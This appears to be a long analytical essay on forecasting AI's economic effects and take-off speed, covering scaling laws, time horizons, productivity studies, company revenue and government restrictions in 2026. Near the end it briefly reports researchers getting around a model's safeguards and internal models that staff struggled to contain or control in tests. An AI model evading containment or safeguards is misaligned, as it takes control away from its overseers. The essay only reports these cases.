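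Scaling laws of this kind have held over many orders of magnitude, which makes them the most reliable part of the estimate. But they predict a model's loss, which does not directly measure its economic value. The loss is an average over all the words in a text, so it counts a wrong adjective in a story much like a wrong digit in a tax return. The effect of a small improvement can also range from large to negligible. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A further rise to 99.9 percent adds less than ten percentage points, although for some customers that gain determines whether the model is usable.

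Since 2024, AI companies have also relied heavily on two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems such as programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The other is letting models use more compute on each answer, for example by writing out long reasoning first. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first such reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

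This faster progress came while growth in the chip supply was slowing, so total compute was a poor guide to it. This was probably because reinforcement learning started as a small share of the budget, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute, which they can't do once it takes up a large share. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR recognised that such training might give only a one-time boost, but thought it more likely to speed up progress.

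Forecasters measure hardware and software progress together as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger.

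### From better models to completed tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, comes closer to measuring useful work. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After updating its test, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In 2025, METR wrote that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

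An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast far more than an error in the horizon itself. METR calculated in 2025 that an AI that can do a month's work would arrive 0.6 years later if the true horizon was half the measured one, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time was twice as long.

The weakness of this measure is that its tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform much worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. AI is still much better at checkable work than at ordinary work. Edelman said in the 2025 podcast that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not be very surprising, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI. That same month, Epoch AI tested six leading models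 on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Even an accurate estimate of AI's time horizon doesn't show how much of the economy's work AI can do. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given time falls in proportion to that time. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks left to people. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI's share of an industry's tasks rises from half to 97 percent in two years. The essay calls this assumption extremely aggressive and notes that automation has spread slowly and fairly steadily over the past 80 years.

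Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason why automation could take longer. In their model, AI needs data from each kind of work, such as a law firm's cases, and firms produce this data mainly by doing the work. Automation may start quickly, but the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power law. If this share were, for example, 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ 5), where t is years since automation began, people would still do half the tasks after 5 years and about 3 percent after 155 years.

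That slow path assumes a fixed stock of capital. When Farboodi and colleagues let firms invest in more capital, their model produces explosive growth in finite time. A shortage of data is therefore a stronger reason for a low estimate in the early years of automation than for a permanent limit on growth.

### Merali's experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali directly tested the relation between compute and economic value by giving professionals AI models of different sizes and measuring their work. Merali recruited 300 translators and randomly assigned each to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The participants translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

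Translators' average time per text fell from about ten minutes to seven when they used any of the models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute reduced the time by 12.3 percent, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. For slower translators, the time fell by 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones.

In a second experiment, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing a statistical test. Participants earned 15 dollars per task and another 15 for high-quality work. Those with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, solely because they worked faster, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of seven.

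People finished tasks faster with newer models, and task time fell by about 8 percent for each year of model progress. The effect of compute by itself was smaller and much less certain, at about 6 percent for each tenfold increase. Even if compute had no effect, random variation would produce an estimate at least that large about 31 percent of the time. If the estimate is right, a thousand times more compute would reduce task time by only about 17 percent. For tasks in which people had to operate other software, such as making a chart and emailing it, the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

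On written and analytical tasks, the quality grades of models working alone rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.5. People who used AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the best models lowered the quality of what the models could produce alone. Anyone who measured only assisted workers would have missed most of the improvement in AI. An employer who saw these grades would have a reason to let the AI work alone, and productivity might then jump.

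Merali's participants used chatbots with text input and few tools, so the study probably understates what the agents of 2026 can do. It also provides little evidence about work that takes days.

Merali put the results into the task-based formula that Acemoglu used. The translation study gave a US productivity gain of 6.9 percent over ten years, and the later study gave 20 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Merali dropped Acemoglu's assumption that firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Dropping this assumption alone multiplies the estimate by more than four. The reason was AI's low running cost. In the translation study, AI for nearly 1,400 tasks cost less than a dollar.

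The estimated 20 percent gain also depends on a questionable step. The formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent, but Merali enters a productivity gain of 175 percent, the level projected for the middle of the decade. Workers who produce 175 percent more per hour need 64 percent less time for the same output, and using 64 percent in the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent. The method also keeps the share of exposed tasks at 20 percent throughout the decade, and a larger share would raise the estimate.

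### From completed tasks to revenue

Once AI can do a task, the cost of using it for that task falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even if running costs fall only fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, a job that needs a billion dollars of compute today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

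Falling prices help users but may not help the companies that pay for scaling. If prices fall 13-fold, use must grow 13-fold for revenue to stay the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, treats cheaper AI output as a reason to doubt the boom. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. Epoch AI also found that AI chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests that demand still exceeded supply.

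Competition makes revenue harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026. A company that spends billions on a new model may therefore have only a few months before customers can get something similar much more cheaply. AI could then be very valuable to the economy while earning its developers too little to pay for further scaling.

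### Turning compute growth into a take-off length

Davidson's 2023 model treats the length of take-off as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that AI needs to get from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. The speed is the yearly growth of effective compute, so

years of take-off = log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

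Take-off lasts 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth, 4 years at tenfold and 2 years at a hundredfold. Davidson expected more than fivefold growth and thought hundredfold growth was possible, because investors would spend far more once AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, and because AI would help with the research. In the simulations, that help shortened take-off by a factor of about 2.5.

The factor of 10,000 is the weakest input. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which by Davidson's reasoning suggests a gap of tenfold or less. But language models seem to need about 10,000 times more compute for some benchmarks than for others, and tasks across a whole economy vary more than benchmarks do. With a tenfold gap and tenfold yearly growth, take-off would last one year.

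Davidson gave these personal probabilities, and called them far from robust:

| | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks across the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Across the economy, if AI needs much less training | 40% | 70% | 90% |

All the rows assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100. The first two rows also use a median training requirement of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, while the last uses 10^31. Epoch AI lists the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, though with much better algorithms than those of 2020. The chance of a take-off lasting less than a year therefore depends heavily on the training requirement, which nobody can measure in advance.

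Economic output could lag far behind AI's abilities. In the growth model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited cognitive labour would only quadruple GDP without more physical capital or better technology. Davidson also gave a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when some AI first became able to disempower humanity. That is roughly 3 percent of world output, which is large by ordinary standards but small compared with most forecasts for transformative AI.

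In Epoch AI's GATE model, investors choose how much of the economy's output to put into chips, chip factories and research, based on the returns they expect. This investment increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Take-off is therefore short if investors expect high returns and invest accordingly. But a model in which investors expect years of profit assumes that they also expect to keep their property and sell what it produces.

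### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, preferred to extrapolate economic trends. Erdil estimated that people earn about 20 trillion dollars a year worldwide from work they could do remotely. If NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent rate, its revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. This extrapolation puts full automation of remote work roughly a decade away.

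Erdil expected it to take longer, with a median estimate of about 20 years and a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled roughly every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's sales had been rising by about the same number of dollars each quarter since early 2023. If that continued, reaching 20 trillion dollars would take centuries, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic.

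The method doesn't require guessing how much compute full automation needs, but it has a similar gap because NVIDIA's revenue measures what companies spend on AI. That spending could reach 20 trillion dollars without AI doing the work, or AI could do the work for much less. Erdil doubted that AI would soon become much cheaper than people at the hardest tasks, because agents use so much compute. He noted that AI revenue per chip had stayed near 10,000 dollars a year despite large improvements in the models.

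That figure may no longer hold. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic was earning at most about $9,000 a year per chip at the end of 2025, but its revenue then more than tripled in three months, far faster than its chip supply grew.

Davidson's model and Erdil's forecast differ mainly over what happens before AI has automated most work. Davidson expects AI to speed up its own development early on. Erdil gave only about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He argued that research also needs experiments and data from the real world. He considered a broad economic explosion plausible later. If Erdil is right, AI would have large economic effects before any take-off, and forecasters would have several years of data to learn from.

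### Why compute forecasts already assume stability

AI companies don't yet fund scaling from their own earnings. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about 9.7 billion dollars, roughly twice its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The large cloud companies that build most of the data centres were on course to spend more on them than their operations brought in.

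An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But investors provide the money because they expect years of sales. They also expect governments to let companies sell their best models, courts to enforce contracts for power and chips, and no disaster to turn the public against AI. Projecting compute to 2035 from the current trend therefore assumes a stable deployment period, so the trend can't serve as separate evidence that the period will last.

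A forecaster can easily make the mistake of projecting ten years of compute growth, working out the economic gain, and then reducing that gain for the chance of an interruption. Some interruptions, such as a financial crash or a ban, would also change how much compute grows, and therefore how capable AI becomes and how likely a later catastrophe is.

If a loss of confidence ended the AI boom, AI companies would still go on training better models for some time, even if many customers had left. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year and investment then stays flat. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year and no chips wear out, the stock still doubles in the next year and is 5.7 times as large after three years, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

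A fast take-off also needs less of this stability than a slow one. If AI goes from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in one year, investors have to stay confident for only that year. Over a ten-year take-off, their confidence has to survive recessions, elections and any accidents.

### If compute growth halves

Halving a rate of exponential growth means that each doubling takes twice as long, so fivefold growth a year becomes 2.2-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what this would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, which gives

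growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 percent more effective training compute, and λ ÷ β is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1 percent more compute for experiments. If both stay constant, halving compute growth also halves the growth of the horizon. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month in about 9 months and one working year in about 22. Halving compute growth would lengthen these times to 19 and 45 months.

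Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't regard this as decisive. A further reason for doubt is that the horizon began growing about twice as fast in 2024 without a matching speed-up in compute growth. Their model also rules out an explosion through software alone. If AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments, algorithms could keep improving at the old rate.

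The table shows both possibilities. It uses Genewein and colleagues' growth factors, Davidson's gap of 10,000, and Merali's formula for US productivity.

| | Current trends | Compute growth halves, algorithms keep pace | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 11-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Length of take-off | 3.8 years | 5.2 years | 7.6 years |
| Productivity gain over ten years, as Merali calculates it | 20% | 16% | 14% |
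| The same, using cost savings | 7.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |

Slower scaling barely changes the productivity estimates, because much of the gain comes from models that already existed in 2025. With no further progress, Merali's method would still give a gain of 9 percent, or 5 percent using cost savings. But slower scaling makes the take-off up to twice as long. People would have more time to adopt AI and make it safe before it could do everything, but markets, laws and human control would have to hold for up to four more years while AI approached that point.

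## What deployment has shown so far

Companies have been selling general-purpose language models for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years is short for a stable deployment period, but long enough to compare some forecasts with events. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, while economists can barely detect an effect on productivity. Governments and AI companies have also held back some of the most capable models.

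### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by almost 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 10 billion dollars, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic earned 17 billion dollars in the same quarter, a figure it published in the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That figure is therefore more reliable than those for OpenAI, which is still privately held and releases no full accounts.

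| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest reported run rate | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $80 billion (end of October) |

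The two columns are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies charge for its models as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these arrangements, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026). Some of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

The run rates in the last row are less reliable than the quarterly figures. A run rate projects current revenue over a full year, and Willison (2026) explains that companies typically multiply the latest month by 12. Some use a quarter or a single day instead, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). The choice can make a large difference. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's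 run rate was revised from about 70 billion dollars to 50 billion, partly for accounting reasons.

Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate went from about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to 30 billion in early April 2026, a rise of about 46 percent a month. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts it at 65 billion in July and 80 billion at the end of October, a rise of about 7 percent a month. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20 percent below its target. Forlini attributes this partly to a poor reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and describes growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic.

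We can't tell from past revenue growth when it will slow, so a forecaster needs a separate reason to expect customers to keep buying. Even 7 percent a month would more than double revenue in a year, and at that pace Anthropic alone would be earning a trillion dollars a year by late 2029. Such projections soon become absurd. Anthropic's run rate grew about 300-fold between 2023 and the spring of 2026, from 100 million dollars to 30 billion. Another six years at that pace would take it to 2.7 quadrillion dollars, about 24 times current world output.

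Revenue also understates how fast AI use is growing, because prices are falling. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

Both companies are spending on the assumption that growth will continue. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it tells investors rivals will beat it if it fails. The sales forecast that justifies the spending therefore depends partly on AI self-improvement, which could also bring about a take-off and end ordinary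 sales.

### What Federal Reserve staff found

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, is the most careful recent survey of AI's effects on the US economy. The economists completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the revenue growth of the second half of the year.

The clearest effects so far have been in investment. Spending on data centres, including the chips inside them, has climbed sharply and is expected to rise further as construction of many announced projects picks up. Demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components. Software prices have also risen, possibly in part because the products now include AI features. Together, these price increases have raised headline inflation.

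Adoption is growing quickly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) similarly describe adoption as widespread but shallow, based on a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, but the researchers measured smaller gains than the executives perceived.

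The effects on employment are small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. For example, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes payroll data on 4.6 million workers, in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has been shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. The decline isn't visible in figures for the whole workforce, and AI may not be the cause, since firms may cut junior jobs for other reasons.

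US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think this is mostly not due to AI, because the rise began before firms had adopted generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, because it is widely adopted, keeps improving and has led to further inventions. These are the usual marks of a general-purpose technology such as electricity.

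### How revenue can soar while productivity barely moves

AI revenue is still small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $5 billion a year earlier, an annualized increase of about $87 billion. The US economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so even if the entire increase had been additional US output, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth.

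The true contribution is smaller because many customers are abroad and many others are businesses. When a law firm pays for an AI subscription, GDP rises only if the firm produces more as a result, since the national accounts treat the subscription as a cost of producing legal services.

Productivity depends on what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A firm that spends 1 million dollars on AI and saves 1.2 million in wages has freed only 200,000 dollars' worth of resources, though the AI company records 1 million in revenue. In the third quarter, the two companies' combined revenue ran at 108 billion dollars a year. Even if customers saved three dollars in other costs for each dollar they spent, the net saving would be 216 billion dollars a year, or about 0.2 percent of world output, which is too little to detect in most countries' productivity statistics.

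Some of the gains may also be hard to count. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms benefited mainly through innovation and higher demand for their products, and much less through lower costs. Official statistics would miss some of these benefits, and Acemoglu's task-based formula would miss most of them because it includes only cost savings.

Another explanation is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises productivity. Lichtenberg describes a study by Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng of how US industries fared after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Productivity dipped slightly for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth at about 0.6 percentage points. Economists call this pattern of a dip followed by a rise a J-curve.

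Peng found that the industries that gained most had done the most to redesign their work. Adopting early or buying the most hardware mattered less. Each dollar invested in computer and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of further investment in software, data and reorganisation. An Atlanta Fed survey implies that US firms will spend about $280 billion on these complements for AI in 2026. At the old ratio, that would support about $165 billion of hardware, while the largest cloud companies plan to spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital this year. Some of the $770 billion will go on buildings or be spent abroad, and official statistics probably miss some reorganisation, but the gap is still very large.

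Employees may slow the process further. In a survey of 2,400 office workers, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. In another survey, more than half said they had recently bypassed their company's AI tools and done a task by hand. Companies that sell AI products or training ran both surveys, which makes the exact figures doubtful.

If ChatGPT's release corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer, Peng's timing implies that the first clear gains will come around 2030 and the peak around 2034. This estimate rests on a single precedent, and AI might spread faster because people can talk to it in ordinary language and it can help with the reorganisation. Still, the J-curve shows why four years of weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI will have small effects.

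The record so far also shows that if deployment were cut short in 2028, firms would have paid for the data centres and gone through much of the disruption but seen hardly any of the gains.

### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, Paul Christiano proposed using AI revenue as evidence about the speed of take-off. If take-off is slow, he argued, general AI systems will generate tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and the eventual automation of the whole economy will look like the natural continuation of a trend. A fast take-off would mean less revenue beforehand, but people who expect one rarely say how much less.

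Christiano filled the gap for them. He assumed that a fast take-off could begin when AI revenue was anywhere from 10 million dollars a year, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to 10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold rise within the range is equally likely to contain the starting point. The range has six such steps. Whenever revenue passes one of them without a take-off, the fast view loses a sixth of its original probability, which gives

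factor in favour of a slow take-off = 6 ÷ (6 − number of tenfold steps passed)

Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about 1 billion dollars. That is two tenfold steps above 10 million, leaving four of the six, so the factor was 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. At the third-quarter rate of 108 billion dollars, revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone is just over four steps above 10 million, and the factor is now about 3.1.

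The table shows the result of starting with equal odds on a slow and a fast take-off. The last two columns extend the range to 100 trillion dollars, which Christiano was willing to do and which favors the fast view more.

| Annual AI revenue | Factor, range up to $10 trillion | Probability of a slow take-off | Factor, range up to $100 trillion | Probability of a slow take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
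| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 60% | 1.4 | 58% |
| $108 billion (two companies, late 2026) | 3.1 | 75% | 2.4 | 70% |
| $200 billion | 3.5 | 78% | 2.6 | 72% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 86% | 3.5 | 78% |
| $5 trillion | 20 | 95% | 5.4 | 84% |

Leaving out Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies makes little difference, because even doubling the total changes the probability by only two or three percentage points. Accounting choices matter little for the same reason. A hundredfold rise in revenue since 2023 has roughly doubled the factor, which is modest evidence.

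Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought a fast take-off likely, rejected the whole procedure. He didn't regard language models as early versions of the AI that would cause it, so his expectation of a fast take-off implied nothing about how much language models would earn. He wrote that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and that it would be wrong to treat the law as assigning equal probability to every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe. He would forecast AI revenue from what current systems can do and how large their markets are.

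Christiano replied that the fast take-off view does make a loose prediction. If ordinary AI systems transform the economy before the more powerful kind arrives, the take-off is slow by definition, so anyone who expects a fast take-off must expect that ordinary AI won't transform the economy first. He asked Byrnes where revenue would level off, and why in principle it could reach a trillion dollars a year but not ten trillion.

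Byrnes thought AI might have an effect comparable to that of the internet and then plateau. He also argued that the early steps in Christiano's theory had never been in doubt. The translation industry was reportedly worth $60 billion a year, and people had known for decades that machines could do some of its work, so nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI revenue would stay below $1 billion. The controversial part of the theory was its prediction of $100 trillion, and early revenue was little evidence either way.

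This objection weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. If the range starts at 1 billion dollars because lower figures were never plausible, today's revenue gives a factor of about 2 instead of 3. Someone who expected revenue to level off between 1 trillion and 10 trillion dollars has no reason yet to change their mind, but would have a strong reason if revenue reached 10 trillion. The numbers in the table therefore depend on a distribution that Christiano chose and his opponents didn't accept. Still, revenue has clearly ruled out a take-off that begins while AI is commercially negligible.

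Byrnes also expected language models to level off as tools that mainly assist skilled people, though he said he could easily be wrong. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are more direct evidence against that expectation than any revenue figure. Carollo and colleagues cite one of these results, the resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research.

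The test has two limits as a guide to how long the stable deployment period will last. First, revenue measures only the AI that companies sell. Christiano suggested that costs might be a better measure, especially if technology companies put most of AI's output back into their own work. Second, a slow take-off can still end in a loss of control. Kokotajlo's scenarios require only that control is lost before AI has sped up world growth, and current revenue is far too small for AI to have done that.

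### The record of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month story, so its predictions can be compared with events. In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026 and a value of about $2.5 trillion. These numbers were aggressive at the time, since no AI company had come close to either.

Revenue has run ahead of the scenario, while the company's value is a little behind it. Anthropic's run rate passed 55 billion dollars between May and July 2026, and by the end of October it was about 45 percent higher than that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about 1.75 trillion dollars at the close of trading on 19 November, its first day on the market. By 4 December the shares were 45 percent above their offer price, which implies a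 value of about 2.2 trillion dollars.

The scenario did worse on how much AI speeds up AI research. When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their predictions in early 2026, they found events overall moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but scored this measure at only 17 percent. They said that when they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early that year. They thought the speedup had grown at roughly the predicted rate, but from a lower starting point.

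If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, the error amounts to a delay of less than a year. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and the new starting point is also their own estimate. The speed-up is a more important measure than revenue or company value, because the scenario's take-off depends on AI doing AI research. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 is also the engineers' own estimate, and probably too high.

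Revenue has grown faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario predicted, while research has progressed more slowly. AI has turned out to be worth more to paying customers, and less to AI researchers, than they assumed. A skeptic could still consider the revenue low, since models that do so well on tests might be expected to earn far more. On this reading, the shortfall suggests that firms find the models hard to use for ordinary work.

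Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* describes fast but fairly ordinary progress. The acceleration begins in early 2027, when AI takes over most of the research, and within months it can do most office work. One critic objected that accurate predictions about the first part lend little support to the second, because the scenario includes little about how AI gets from benchmark scores to the many awkward parts of real jobs. Lifland thinks evidence for or against an explosion will appear beforehand, but that people will have to look for it carefully. The record so far supports the view that AI companies can grow as fast as the scenario requires, but it doesn't yet show whether the take-off will follow.

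An earlier forecast by Kokotajlo can be tested more fully because its end date has arrived. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, he expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force by now, but he has since said it has been less effective than he feared. This is mild evidence against his idea that persuasion tools could wreck public reasoning before AI has large economic effects.

### Interruptions in 2026

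The longest interruption of 2026 affected one customer, the US federal government, which blacklisted Anthropic in March over national security concerns. By June, the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's private business more than made up for the loss, and revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter.

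In the most drastic intervention, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest and most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a company statement published by MLex (2026). The government lifted the controls on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 then returned gradually. Mythos 5 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, so the interruption lasted longer for customers elsewhere.

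Anthropic kept selling its older models throughout the withdrawal, so it must have lost much less than the $2.6 billion that 19 days without any sales would have cost at a run rate of about $50 billion. Its run rate was higher in July than in May. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after the withdrawal, but the figures don't show that the withdrawal caused the slowdown.

Investors had more reason to worry about what the order implied for the future. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the order had cut the chance of Anthropic listing its shares by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, mainly because the company would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. But in November Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in the largest share offering ever, so investors evidently found the risk tolerable.

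OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it initially gave only some customers access to GPT-5.6, while its earlier models stayed on sale. The limit cannot have lasted long, because Blake names a version of GPT-5.6 among the products that drove OpenAI's business sales in the third quarter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these government interventions amount to a licensing system, even though the executive order behind the government's testing programme states that it does not create one.

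In November, the companies themselves began holding models back. The Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* described internal models far more capable than anything on sale, which staff had struggled to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release these models safely, and some wanted training to stop. Others were discussing whether to use future models only inside the company. OpenAI said new safety requirements might delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

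This case has no end date, and commercial use of the existing models has continued without a break. It is also the closest real example so far of Kokotajlo's scenario in which nobody sells the best AI. A gap between internal and public models makes all the evidence on deployment harder to interpret, because revenue, adoption and productivity figures describe the models customers can buy, while the chance of a take-off depends on the best models that exist.

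The most recent dispute is about research. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, after the companies told the government that they had found weaknesses. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced restrictions on access to the findings and new safeguards in their models, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, saying that others would make the same discoveries anyway. So far the request has not interrupted sales or, as far as the statement shows, the research.

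These cases show that companies may not always be free to sell their best models. But they would barely change a ten-year estimate of AI's economic effects. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days, about half a percent of a decade, and could use a slightly worse model in the meantime. Even if every model reached customers a year late, most of the gains would be delayed, not lost. At any given time, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would be about 2 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and one growing at 30 percent a year would be 23 percent smaller.

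The restrictions fell mainly on the newest and most capable models, which matters more than how long the restrictions lasted. Low estimates such as Acemoglu's depend on tools that firms already have and no government has tried to withdraw. High estimates depend on models that don't exist yet or that companies are reluctant to release. The chance of an interruption therefore seems to rise with AI's capability, so the growth that forecasters expect from the most capable systems is the most exposed.

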